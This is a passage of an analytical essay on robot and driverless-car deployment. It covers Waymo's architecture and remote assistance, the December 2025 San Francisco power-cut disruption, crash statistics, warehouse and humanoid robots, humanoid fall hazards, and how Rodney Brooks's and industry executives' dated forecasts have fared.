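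### Testing, fault-finding and guarantees

The argument that modules are easier to test and repair would hold even if a single model succeeded equally often. Ahn and colleagues traced 65 per cent of SayCan's errors to the language model and 35 per cent to the estimates of whether an action would succeed. Shi and colleagues had a person replace the part of Hi Robot that decides what to do. The policy carried out the person's commands almost flawlessly, so most of the earlier failures must have come from poor decisions rather than poor movement. An end-to-end network has no obvious part that a person could replace in this way.

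A readable interface also makes failures easier to trace. Harness VLA logs every command and its result, so an engineer can see whether a failed attempt began with the wrong object or a missed grasp. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes other robot systems whose control logic engineers can inspect. Helix lacks part of this advantage because its layers exchange numbers that people can't interpret, although engineers can still test each layer separately.

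A robot's checks usually guarantee only a few properties of its movement, unlike Lean's checks, which cover a whole proof. A hand-written check can reject a command from the general-purpose model that would push a joint beyond its limit. But Zhou and colleagues point out that their controller's checks do not guarantee that the arm will avoid a collision or that a grasp will hold. Such limited checks can still matter a great deal, since a limit on speed or force protects a person standing nearby even when the model has misinterpreted the task.

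Testing modules separately has its own weakness, as one of Galbot's experiments illustrates. A scripted humanoid had to push a box to a target, and the researchers could change how it approached the box, where it placed its hands, or both.

| Change | Final distance from target (cm) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0 |
| Approach only | 36.8 |
| Hand placement only | 23.1 |
| Both | 5.0 |

Only the combination succeeded. The table comes from a single starting position, and the robot's heading and speed varied slightly, so the exact distances mean little. But an engineer who tested the new approach alone would have rejected it because it made the result worse. The correct hand placement depended on where the robot stood, so testing the parts separately could not replace testing the whole robot.

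## Records of robots and driverless cars in service

Driverless taxis provide a long public record of machines with partly learned control software operating among people without an operator on board. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven more than 200 million miles this way by August 2026. Taxis don't have to grip anything, so their record is weak evidence about dexterity, but it shows what happens when hundreds of machines face the same problem at once.

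### How Waymo divides the work

Waymo has moved part of the way towards a single large model. Early driverless cars had separate modules to detect pedestrians, track other cars and read traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this "modular spaghetti" and considers it impossible to maintain at scale. The company now relies on a few large models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains how they fit together, using the example of a vehicle on fire ahead with an open lane next to it.

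1. A sensor fusion encoder combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It quickly locates the vehicle and the free space around it.
2. A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on driving data, recognises the fire and signals that the car should turn round or take another route.
3. A world decoder uses both results to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path.
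4. A separate validation layer checks the path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks it if it breaks a rule or risks a collision.

Engineers can train the first three parts together, end to end. But the network also outputs explicit objects and road features, which the validation layer can check. The full-size models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them.

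Waymo separates the encoder from the vision-language model mainly for speed. It found vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial reasoning on their own. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov gives the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels 13 metres in a second, so a model that needs even one second to respond is too slow for that situation.

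The validation layer is more controversial. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice-president named Thirumalai said the company had tried such systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at its scale. This testimony is relevant because few companies have driven enough miles to notice rare failures. But Waymo's post gives no test results for the systems it rejected, and the company has a commercial reason to argue that its rivals' approach is unsafe.

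Even if Waymo is right, its design supports the case for a separate checker, but not for hand-written rules as such. Waymo describes the validation layer as AI-based, although the limits that layer enforces are fixed.

### What remote assistance does

Waymo's cars can also request help from people. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published letters in which Waymo and other companies describe this work. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a human agent, who sees information from the car and usually replies within seconds. Some questions are simple, such as whether a passenger has left the car dirty. In harder cases, the agent may suggest a path around an obstacle. The car continues to control its own steering and brakes, and it can reject the suggestion. Waymo says the car resolves most of its questions before an agent answers.

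Other companies give their staff more control. Tesla's operators can, as a last resort, drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 it had been used only in training.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned Waymo and six other companies for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and none would disclose how often their cars send requests for help.

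The published totals give a rough upper limit on how often agents could help the cars. Seventy agents working around the clock put in 11,760 hours a week, while the cars drove about four million miles, or 340 miles per agent-hour. If each answer took 30 seconds and the agents never paused, they could answer one question every 2.8 miles. With ten-second answers, they could answer about one a mile. In his annual review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reports a belief that cars get human help every few miles. The staffing figures are compatible with that rate, but equally with a much lower one.

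The car can reject an agent's advice, but this safeguard is also imperfect. Markey's staff cite a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after an agent gave the car incorrect information. The path past the bus may have been physically clear, in which case a check for collisions alone would not have caught the mistake.

### The San Francisco power cut

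On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. In a January filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) described how these requests piled up. The table combines Waymo's account with the city's, which is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

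| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 14:20 | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| 17:00 | Requests for confirmation start to exceed the usual volume by a wide margin |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
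| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about stuck cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. Some of these stops were unrelated to dark signals, and more than 96 per cent of the 1,593 ended with the car driving on by itself. The figure of more than 1,500 stalled cars in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and from the county transport authority, SFCTA, is actually the number of stops. Waymo's staff or tow trucks had to collect about 60 cars.

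The city identified 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers 42 a serious undercount because its staff were busy with the emergency. Dispatchers spent a total of more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stuck car held up a city bus or tram for 41 minutes.

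Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. A laboratory trial of one car at one dark junction would probably have succeeded. The weak point was the small group of human agents whom all the cars relied on for confirmation, even though each confirmation request makes a single crossing safer. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had caused no such trouble in smaller power cuts.

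Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden rises in these requests. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. Brooks regards this as removing a safety feature because the company lacked the staff to support it. Whether he is right depends on how reliably the cars could make these decisions without help. Waymo has not disclosed how many of the 7,000 crossings a person had confirmed, so the total does not show how the cars would have performed without confirmation.

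Outsiders learned these details slowly. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first treated the number of stops as confidential. The company released it three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, its representatives declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic or how many extra staff they had hired. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that governments need to regulate remote assistance. California already had a law that, from July 2026, requires operators to connect emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds.

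### Crashes, freeways and recalls

Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026 and more than half a million by November. Its latest safety analysis, reported in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June. Waymo found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. An earlier Waymo presentation, covering 170 million miles to the end of 2025, gave reductions of 82 to 92 per cent for three kinds of crash, so the result has held as the fleet has grown.

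The calculation compares two rates:

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{Waymo crashes per million miles}}{\text{human crashes per million miles}}$$

If people had 4 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's cars had 0.72, for example, the reduction would be 82 per cent. Waymo's rate includes crashes that other drivers caused. Its researchers calculate the human rate from police reports and traffic volumes in the cities where it operates. They adjust that rate for unreported crashes and for where in each city the cars drive most.

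The human rate is most open to dispute, because it relies on estimates and Waymo chose the method. The average also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. But to erase a gap of 82 per cent, the true human rate would have to be less than a fifth of the estimate.

A distance of 270 million miles is too short for a reliable comparison of deaths with human drivers. Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause or suffer about three deaths over that distance. The record also comes from selected places. Brooks notes that none of the ten American cities where Waymo operated or planned to operate in 2026 gets more than an occasional dusting of snow.

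In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Fortune, Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but continued its service on city streets. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that Waymo had also issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of which still had no fix.

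Waymo says that nobody was hurt on the freeways and no cars collided, so its crash rate does not include these failures. The crash rate also excludes ambulance delays. A driverless car can be much safer than people in ordinary traffic and still do things that almost no person would do, such as driving around a police roadblock. These failures resemble those that Epoch AI found in office work, where models that were expert at most steps misjudged what the situation required.

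### Warehouse robots with one job

Warehouses are more controlled than streets, and purpose-built machines dominate them. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. Many of them are low, wheeled machines that carry shelves or carts across floors that Amazon laid out for them. The company introduced a learned module that coordinates the robots' routes, and expects it to make their travel 10 per cent more efficient.

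Ambi Robotics' sorting arms have handled more than 100 million parcels and gathered 22 years of data. If those are years of operation, each arm handled about 520 parcels an hour, and the "few" drops an hour that Goldberg mentions are well under 1 per cent. A customer can tolerate that rate for parcels, because most survive a fall and a worker can pick them up, but not for glasses of water.

The robot at Robust.AI, the company that employs Brooks, is a cart that works alongside people in distribution centres and leaves the difficult grasping to them. *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, Fernholz's New York Times profile of Brooks, contrasts such single-purpose machines with humanoids. Robust.AI's repost of the article gives no figures for speed, reliability or sales, so the example illustrates Brooks's design philosophy but doesn't show how well it works.

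All of these figures come from companies that sell or depend on the robots. They are good evidence that specialised robots can be worth what they cost, but not that a general-purpose robot would do worse in the same warehouse, because the specialised ones had years of development and often a building designed around them.

### A general policy folds laundry and packs orders

Physical Intelligence has tried selling one broadly trained policy to companies with different robots and jobs. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) gives results from two of these companies. Weave Robotics used the π0.6 policy to fold customers' clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra used it to pack online orders in a warehouse. Each company first fine-tuned the policy for its job.

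In the one full packing shift for which the post gives a figure, the robot ran by itself 96.4 per cent of the time. The post shows laundry results only in a chart, but RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) attributes a figure of 92 per cent to Sergey Levine. The same article puts the packing speed at 165 items an hour. If these percentages held over an eight-hour shift, a person would have to help for about 17 minutes with packing and 38 with laundry.

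These results look far better than the 52 per cent average that fine-tuned π0.6 policies reached on Holson's household challenges, but they measure something different. In Holson's challenges, a robot failed if it did not finish the task. In the laundromat and the warehouse, a remote worker takes over when the robot gets stuck, and only the time spent helping counts against the robot. A robot that needs 30 seconds of help with every tenth shirt can have a high autonomy figure and still be unable to finish a basket alone. eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* describes the same arrangement for Isaac 0, the stationary version that Weave sells for homes.

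The trials give some support to scaling. Ultra reports that each new version of the policy, from π0 to π0.5 to π0.6, clearly improved performance in its warehouses. When Physical Intelligence included Weave's data in pretraining, human interventions per load of laundry fell by half and repeated missed grasps fell by 42 per cent. Goldberg hopes for this kind of improvement from robots that collect data at work. However, Weave and Ultra wrote their own sections of the post, both have robots to sell, and the packing figure comes from a single shift chosen for filming.

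### How many robots can one helper cover?

If a laundry robot needs help 8 per cent of the time, simple division suggests that one helper could look after twelve robots:

$$\frac{1}{0.08} = 12.5$$

This works only if the robots take turns. Suppose each of the twelve is in trouble 8 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that two or more need help at the same moment is

$$1 - 0.92^{12} - 12 \times 0.08 \times 0.92^{11} \approx 0.25$$

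At least one robot would be waiting a quarter of the time. In practice the waiting would be worse, because the helper would be busy almost constantly and a queue would build up.

Sharing a larger pool of helpers among more robots makes it less likely that requests will outnumber helpers. With one helper for eight robots, two or more robots would need help at once about 13 per cent of the time. With 15 helpers for 120 robots, the same ratio, requests would outnumber helpers only about 3 per cent of the time. This is a good reason for Waymo to send questions from every city to one pool of agents.

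Pooling helps when robots fail independently, but not when a single cause stops many at once. If a network fault or an unfamiliar type of packaging stopped all 120 robots, 105 of them would have to wait. The power cut was an event of this kind. Even if all 70 of Waymo's agents had ignored every other city, there would have been only one for every twelve of the 829 cars that passed through the area. On an ordinary day, the same number of agents served more than three times as many cars without difficulty.

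The average rate of human help is therefore a poor guide to the number of requests in the worst hour. An operator also needs to know how strongly requests cluster and what the machines do while they wait. A laundry robot can stop with a shirt half folded and lose only time, but a car that stops at a junction obstructs traffic.

### Humanoids at work

Humanoid robots get the most publicity but have the least recorded service. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 of them in 2025. Shipments are a poor measure of how many are working, because laboratories buy humanoids for research, other customers buy them for display, and robot companies use them to collect training data. Scientific American reported that most were still in training, either in simulators or with people steering them.

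One of the best-documented factory jobs was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure AI says its Figure 02 robots worked for about eleven months, eventually in ten-hour weekday shifts. A robot took sheet-metal parts from a rack and placed them in a fixture with a tolerance of 5 millimetres, and conventional robot arms then welded them. Figure reports that its robots ran for more than 1,250 hours, handled over 90,000 parts and contributed to 30,000 cars. It aimed for a cycle of 84 seconds, with more than 99 per cent of parts correctly placed in each shift.

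The totals average three parts per car and 24 cars an hour, or one car every 150 seconds. That is much slower than the 84-second target, though the robot may have spent some of that time waiting for the production line. The deployment is evidence that a humanoid can do repetitive factory work for months. But the job made little use of the human shape, since the robot stood at one station and handled a few kinds of part. The job was also far narrower than the housework that humanoid companies advertise.

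Some robotics executives are cautious about humanoids. Brooks quotes a Wall Street Journal report from December 2025 in which Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, said his company was still working out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work". In the same report Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave, called humanoids the right idea but said the technology was not ready. Weave's laundry robot for homes does not walk. Fernholz describes a $20,000 home humanoid from 1X Technologies, whose employees supplement the robot's abilities by controlling it remotely.

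Partly humanlike robots have lasted longer in factories when they had no legs. Brooks's former company, Rethink Robotics, delivered thousands of Baxter and Sawyer robots, which had arms and a head, between 2012 and 2018. One Sawyer in an Oregon factory ran for 35,236 hours, the equivalent of four years nonstop, before its owner shut it down in late 2025. Velagapudi is more hopeful than Brooks about the next generation. He told Fernholz that a general-purpose robot can be valuable without matching human dexterity, and the BMW job fits that view.

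### Why large walking robots are dangerous to stand near

Brooks argues that current full-size walking robots are not safe within arm's reach, which is where a humanoid has to be to help an elderly person out of bed. People walk with springy legs that store energy in the tendons and return it at the next step. Most humanoids are stiff, and powerful motors keep them upright by moving the legs quickly whenever the robot starts to tip. If the correction fails, the metal legs are already moving fast, no longer have the ground to push against, and hit anyone in the way.

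Small humanoids can seem harmless, but the danger grows faster than the height. If every length increases by a factor $s$, the volume and therefore the mass increase by $s^3$. At the same speed, a robot twice as tall carries eight times as much energy. Brooks notes that the real factor could be higher, because a heavier body needs proportionally thicker legs. A fall adds another factor, since the energy released is

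$$E = mgh$$

and the body's centre of mass also starts from twice the height $h$. A toppling robot of double the size therefore releases about 16 times as much energy. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size robot that is walking.

The usual safety device on an industrial robot is a red button that cuts power to the motors. This works for an arm bolted to the floor, but a balancing robot that loses power may fall on the person who pressed the button. Rethink had a milder version of this problem, because a person might be under one of its robots' arms. Its engineers designed a circuit that made the unpowered motors act as brakes, so the arms came down slowly. Brooks thinks a similar device for legs may be possible, but nobody had invented one when he wrote in January 2026.

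The simplest way to keep workers safe around humanoid robots is to keep them apart. Someone apparently from Agility, replying to Brooks's essay, points out that factories already accept robots in fenced workcells, and that humanoids can work there too. The writer adds that motors can now imitate the springiness of tendons, that work on safety standards for humanoids has begun, and that 24 months is a conservative estimate for a robot that can safely leave its cell in a factory. A fence protects workers, but it also removes much of the reason for giving a robot a human shape, which is to let it share spaces with people.

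Another answer is to make the robot lighter, as many manufacturers are doing. Brooks takes this as a sign that they agree with his analysis. However, a light robot can carry less and cannot support a person who is about to fall. 1X told Fernholz that new mechanisms make its home robot "uniquely safe and compliant around people", but offered no injury data. Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM International does not consider humanoids inherently unsafe, but he wants clear guidelines, especially for homes, where nobody has been trained in how to behave around them.

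Safety features can also reduce a robot's performance. Industry observers told Fernholz that Rethink struggled commercially because the mechanisms that made its arms safe also made them less precise, although Brooks blames the unfamiliar design. A broad wheeled base avoids part of this trade-off because it keeps a robot upright when its power fails. A wheeled robot cannot climb stairs, but warehouses and factories seldom require it to.

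## Dated forecasts by individuals and companies, and their results

Forecasts about robots are harder to check than service records of working machines, because most give no date or define the event loosely. Brooks has tried to avoid both faults since 1 January 2018, when he published *My Dated Predictions* (2018), a set of forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will be 95.

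### How Brooks dates a forecast

The forecasts use three labels. "NET 2028" means that something will happen no earlier than 2028, "BY 2031" that it will happen by 2031, and "NIML" ("not in my lifetime") that it will not happen before 2050. A few combine a NET and a BY date to give a window.

Brooks set the dates with a rule of thumb based on how far each technology had already come. He assumed that a technology was a very long way off if nobody had demonstrated it in a laboratory, and still a long way off if only prototypes existed. He expected fast progress only where a version was already in wide use and most of the remaining work was gradual improvement. He therefore considered electric cars easy and flying cars hard. He said his driverless-car milestones referred to viable businesses, not demonstrations.

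In his reviews, Brooks colours a forecast green if it was accurate, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. In late July 2026, he shortened the tables and judged seven forecasts before their dates had arrived (Brooks, 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*). That left 19 open, five of them marked NIML ("not in my lifetime"). The table shows ten of the original forecasts on cars, robots and AI.

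| Forecast of January 2018 | Date | What has happened | Brooks's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driverless taxi service in a major US city, with restrictions | NET 2022 | Waymo opened a service in a Phoenix suburb in 2020, with remote overseers | Accurate |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo planned to be in ten by the end of 2026 | Accurate, called early |
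| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in one major city | NET 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by 2024 | "Hemming and hawing" |
| Investors see that "X + deep learning" is not enough | NET 2021 | Many had done so by 2020, in his view | Too pessimistic |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Large language models became famous | Accurate |
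| Conversational agent with long-term context, in use | 2025 | Chatbots converse well, but he finds their memory inadequate | Too optimistic |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home, laboratory demonstration | NET 2026 | He had seen none by July 2026 | Not before its date |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | NET 2028 | He knows of no solid demonstration of even one | Accurate, called early |
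| Robot that carries a parcel from van to hallway, in use | NET 2028 | He has seen no plausible demonstration | Accurate, called early |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Articulated hands have improved very slowly, he says | Open |

### Fifty cities before 2028

Strictly, nobody can confirm Brooks's NET 2028 taxi forecast until the end of 2027, but he ruled it correct 18 months early because he could see no way for the event to happen in time. Waymo served three cities at the end of 2024 and five at the end of 2025, and had promised ten by the end of 2026, which Brooks expected it to achieve. To prove him wrong, it would then have to reach 50 during 2027, and it had announced no plan to do so. Zoox, the only other American company he counts, had smaller service areas in two cities.

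The ruling looks safe, and the date may even turn out to be a good estimate. If Waymo kept doubling its number of cities each year from ten at the end of 2026, it would reach 50 after

$$\log_2\left(\frac{50}{10}\right) \approx 2.3 \text{ years}$$

or in the spring of 2029. Doubling is a generous assumption, since each new city needs cars, depots and permits, and some of the remaining cities have snow. But a forecaster who wrote "no earlier than 2028" in 2018 and saw the event in 2029 would have done very well. If it happened in 2045 instead, Brooks's scorecard would show the same green mark.

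### What a NET forecast risks

A NET forecast is correct if the event does not happen before the stated date, so anyone who believed that robots would never do any of the things in the table would have got nearly all the same green marks as Brooks. He recognised this problem and reserved pale blue for NET forecasts that were correct but whose events still showed no sign of happening years later. In January 2022 he used it for his forecast of a freeway lane for driverless cars, after concluding that nobody was trying to build one.

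His forecasts also lack probabilities, so a reader cannot distinguish a near-certainty from a hunch. Weather forecasters deal with this by using the Brier score:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster makes ten NET claims and one of the events arrives early. If we treat each claim as a probability of zero that the event would happen before its date, the score is 0.10. A forecaster who gave each event a 10 per cent chance would score 0.09, and one who gave each an even chance would score 0.25. Someone who thinks nothing will ever happen would get the same 0.10 as the careful forecaster with ten NET dates. We can tell those two apart only if the forecaster also says when the events will happen.

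Brooks's deadlines are therefore a harder test than his NET dates. Including spaceflight, nine of his 2018 forecasts gave a latest date of 2027 or earlier, and he marked six of them correct. Three of those six concerned what academics and journalists would say about the limits of deep learning, and he noted in 2018 that the academics were already saying it. The three misses all proved harder or slower than he had expected: the conversational agent, a second American company carrying people into orbit by 2022, and suborbital tourist flights more than once a week by 2026.

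That pattern supports his general belief that technology takes longer than people think, himself included. It also means that his strong record on NET dates is little evidence of how well he can predict when an event will happen. The NET dates were still somewhat informative when he wrote them, because others disagreed. Carmakers were promising fully autonomous cars within a few years, and people on social media called him far too pessimistic for saying that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of American sales before 2027. In 2025 electric cars made up less than 8.5 per cent of American sales.

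### Definitions that moved

Brooks also decides whether each event has happened, which matters a lot for driverless taxis. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (2020), he refused to count Waymo's service in Chandler, Arizona, because Chandler was only the 84th largest city in the country, the service was at first open to a few hundred approved customers, and a person monitored every ride remotely. These objections are reasonable, but he also complained that the taxis stopped when it rained, although his own forecast had allowed weather restrictions.

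In his 2018 forecasts about driverless cars, Brooks meant cars that needed no human control at all. By the end of 2024, Waymo was running a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like the one he had forecast for no earlier than 2032. Brooks (2025) created a new category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that resemble the forecast but are not what the industry had promised. He pointed out that people still intervened remotely and that Waymo's cars were less flexible than human drivers about where they stopped.

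In July 2026 Brooks relaxed the definition for his 50-city forecast to count services with remote assistance. This made the forecast easier to refute, and he presented it as a concession. But he did not apply the relaxed definition to his NET 2032 forecast for San Francisco. A neutral judge would use one definition for both. Both forecasts stand under the strict definition, but under the relaxed one the San Francisco forecast is probably wrong by eight years, while the 50-city forecast still stands. Brooks could still argue that Waymo has not shown that it can make a profit, which was his original test of a milestone, but he based his ruling on the remote assistance.

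Brooks gave the date of his first-taxi forecast as no earlier than (NET) 2022 in 2018 and in the scorecards of 2020 and 2021, but it appears as NET 2021 from 2023 onwards, although he says that he has never edited the original columns. The change is probably a copying error and does not affect his verdict, since he had already ruled that no such service existed before 2022.

### Are language models "beyond deep learning"?

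In 2018 Brooks forecast that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He added that someone was already working on it and had published papers about it. He now considers large language models to be that next big thing. ChatGPT became famous in 2023, within his forecast period, and the paper that introduced the transformer appeared in 2017, before he made the forecast.

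Language models do not fit the words "beyond deep learning", because they are deep neural networks. In January 2022, Brooks himself noted two or three candidates but did not accept them because they all came out of deep learning. A year later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (2023), he thought that many researchers were converging on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He did not settle on language models until January 2024.

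Brooks's best defence is a 2018 comment replying to a reader he addressed as Yann, who had objected that the general idea of deep learning would not go away. Brooks agreed, and explained that he expected a new "poster child" for AI, which applicants to graduate schools would mention more often than deep learning. Language models match that description well, so he was right that the fashion would change. His forecast was wrong, or is still open, about a change of method, which matters more to the dispute over scaling because language models are a scaled-up version of what already existed.

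Some of his comments outside his scored tables have fared worse. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (2021), he wrote that the rambling output of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would keep it out of any serious product. Less than two years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on an improved version of GPT-3. In January 2023 he wrote that language models "may find a niche" but that their novelty would wear off. A year later he advised people to get their thick coats because another AI winter (a collapse in funding and interest) might be just around the corner, a warning quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). No such winter had come by late 2026, but this does not refute the warning, since he wrote only that one "might" be near.

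### What surprised him

Brooks answers "No and yes" to the question of whether he saw language models coming. He expected something big, but had no idea what it would be. In January 2025 he described the models' ability to work across human languages as miraculous, and said researchers did not really understand why they work so well.

He was also surprised by SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times in the eight years before his 2018 forecasts and 582 times in total by January 2026. He calculates a sustained growth rate of 38 per cent a year, which he calls very high for any complex technology. This is a useful benchmark for robot makers because rockets, like robots, are physical products that someone has to build and maintain.

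Most of the other errors he admits were too optimistic. He had expected governments to fund research on robots for elderly care once they saw how few carers there would be, and he had hoped for laboratory demonstrations of parcel delivery by 2025, but neither happened. He says that he too was taken in by the excitement of 2018.

### Carmakers and Musk under the same rules

The companies Brooks was arguing against mostly made BY forecasts, which fail if the event comes late. He tracks about twenty predictions by car and technology executives, taken from a March 2017 version of a web page. By January 2021, 12 had passed their dates without coming true, and by January 2026, 18 had. He says none has come true since, even late.

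The table adds more recent forecasts, including several about humanoid robots.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daimler's chairman, 2014 | Fully autonomous vehicles could be ready | 2025 | Missed; the company announced a "reality check" in 2019 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | Fully autonomous cars | 2024 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | One million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | None |
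| Musk, October 2024 | Unsupervised self-driving in Texas and California | 2025 | Missed for paying customers |
| Musk, October 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin | 2025 | Cut within weeks to doubling a fleet that began with 30 |
| Musk, July 2024 | Useful Optimus humanoids at work inside Tesla | 2025 | Missed |
| Jensen Huang, January 2026 | Robots with some human-level abilities | 2026 | Too vague to score |
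| Head of a humanoid-robot company | Humanoids in 10 per cent of US households | 2030 | Open |

Musk's forecasts about driverless cars have repeatedly been wrong. After the million robotaxis did not appear in 2020, he forecast full autonomy for 2021. Brooks counted the October 2024 forecast as the eleventh year in a row in which Musk had promised the same milestone for the following year. In 2025 Musk wanted to expand the Austin service to six more metropolitan areas by December, but it reached none of them. In July 2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla's taxis still had an employee on board or in a car following behind.

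Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, has followed a similar course. In July 2024 Musk said that Tesla would have useful humanoids in low production for its own factories in 2025. On an earnings call in January 2026, he said that Optimus was still in research and development and was not doing a significant amount of factory work. He also said that month that Tesla would probably sell the robot to the public by the end of 2027.

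The same rules should also account for how far each forecast was from the actual date. Ford aimed to bring driverless technology to market in 2021, but gave up in 2022, when it and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo, after spending $3.6 billion. Waymo was offering rides to the public in San Francisco by 2024. For a remotely assisted taxi service in one major city, Ford's date was about three years too early, and Brooks's forecast of no earlier than 2032 was about eight years too late. This comparison favours Ford, because the carmakers had promised cars that needed no remote help, and Ford never delivered one. Still, Ford's date was closer than Brooks's on this question, which a scorecard that marks forecasts only as right or wrong would not show.

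### Forecasts about humanoids

At the CES trade show in January 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was asked about robots with human-level capabilities and forecast that they would have "some" such abilities that year. With less than a month of the year left, whether he was right depends on what counts as "some". Generalist's box-folding alone could be enough, but on a stricter reading the forecast could fail because even trained policies for humanoids with jointed fingers still fail often in simulation. Nvidia sells chips to robot makers, so Huang has a reason to sound confident.

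The household forecast is far more precise, and a rough calculation shows how much it demands. The United States has about 130 million households, so 10 per cent would be 13 million robots. Manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. If every humanoid shipped from 2025 to 2030 went to a different American home, and shipments grew by a factor $g$ each year, the forecast would require

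$$13{,}000\,(1 + g + g^2 + g^3 + g^4 + g^5) = 13{,}000{,}000$$

which gives a $g$ of about 3.7. Shipments would have to nearly quadruple every year for five years. Falcon 9's launches, which surprised Brooks by their speed, grew by a factor of 1.38 a year. Small consumer electronics have sometimes grown faster than that, but a humanoid also has to be safe and useful in a home before anyone will want one.

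Experts without products to sell can also be too optimistic. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would be better than them within five years. Brooks counts this as wrong because demand for radiologists has grown. Demand is a fair test of Hinton's advice but a weak test of his claim about ability, since a hospital may need radiologists for many reasons even if a network reads scans better. The same distinction between what a machine can do and whether anyone will use it applies to forecasts about robots.

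### Gary Marcus's predictions

Sceptics of language models have the same problem as Brooks, because many of their predictions come true if nothing changes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, publishes lists of predictions for the coming year. He sorted his 2025 predictions by how confident he was, which improved on Brooks's method. Among other things, he expected AI agents to remain unreliable and no company to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine as capable as a person at most mental work). He graded the list himself and judged that most of it had come true.

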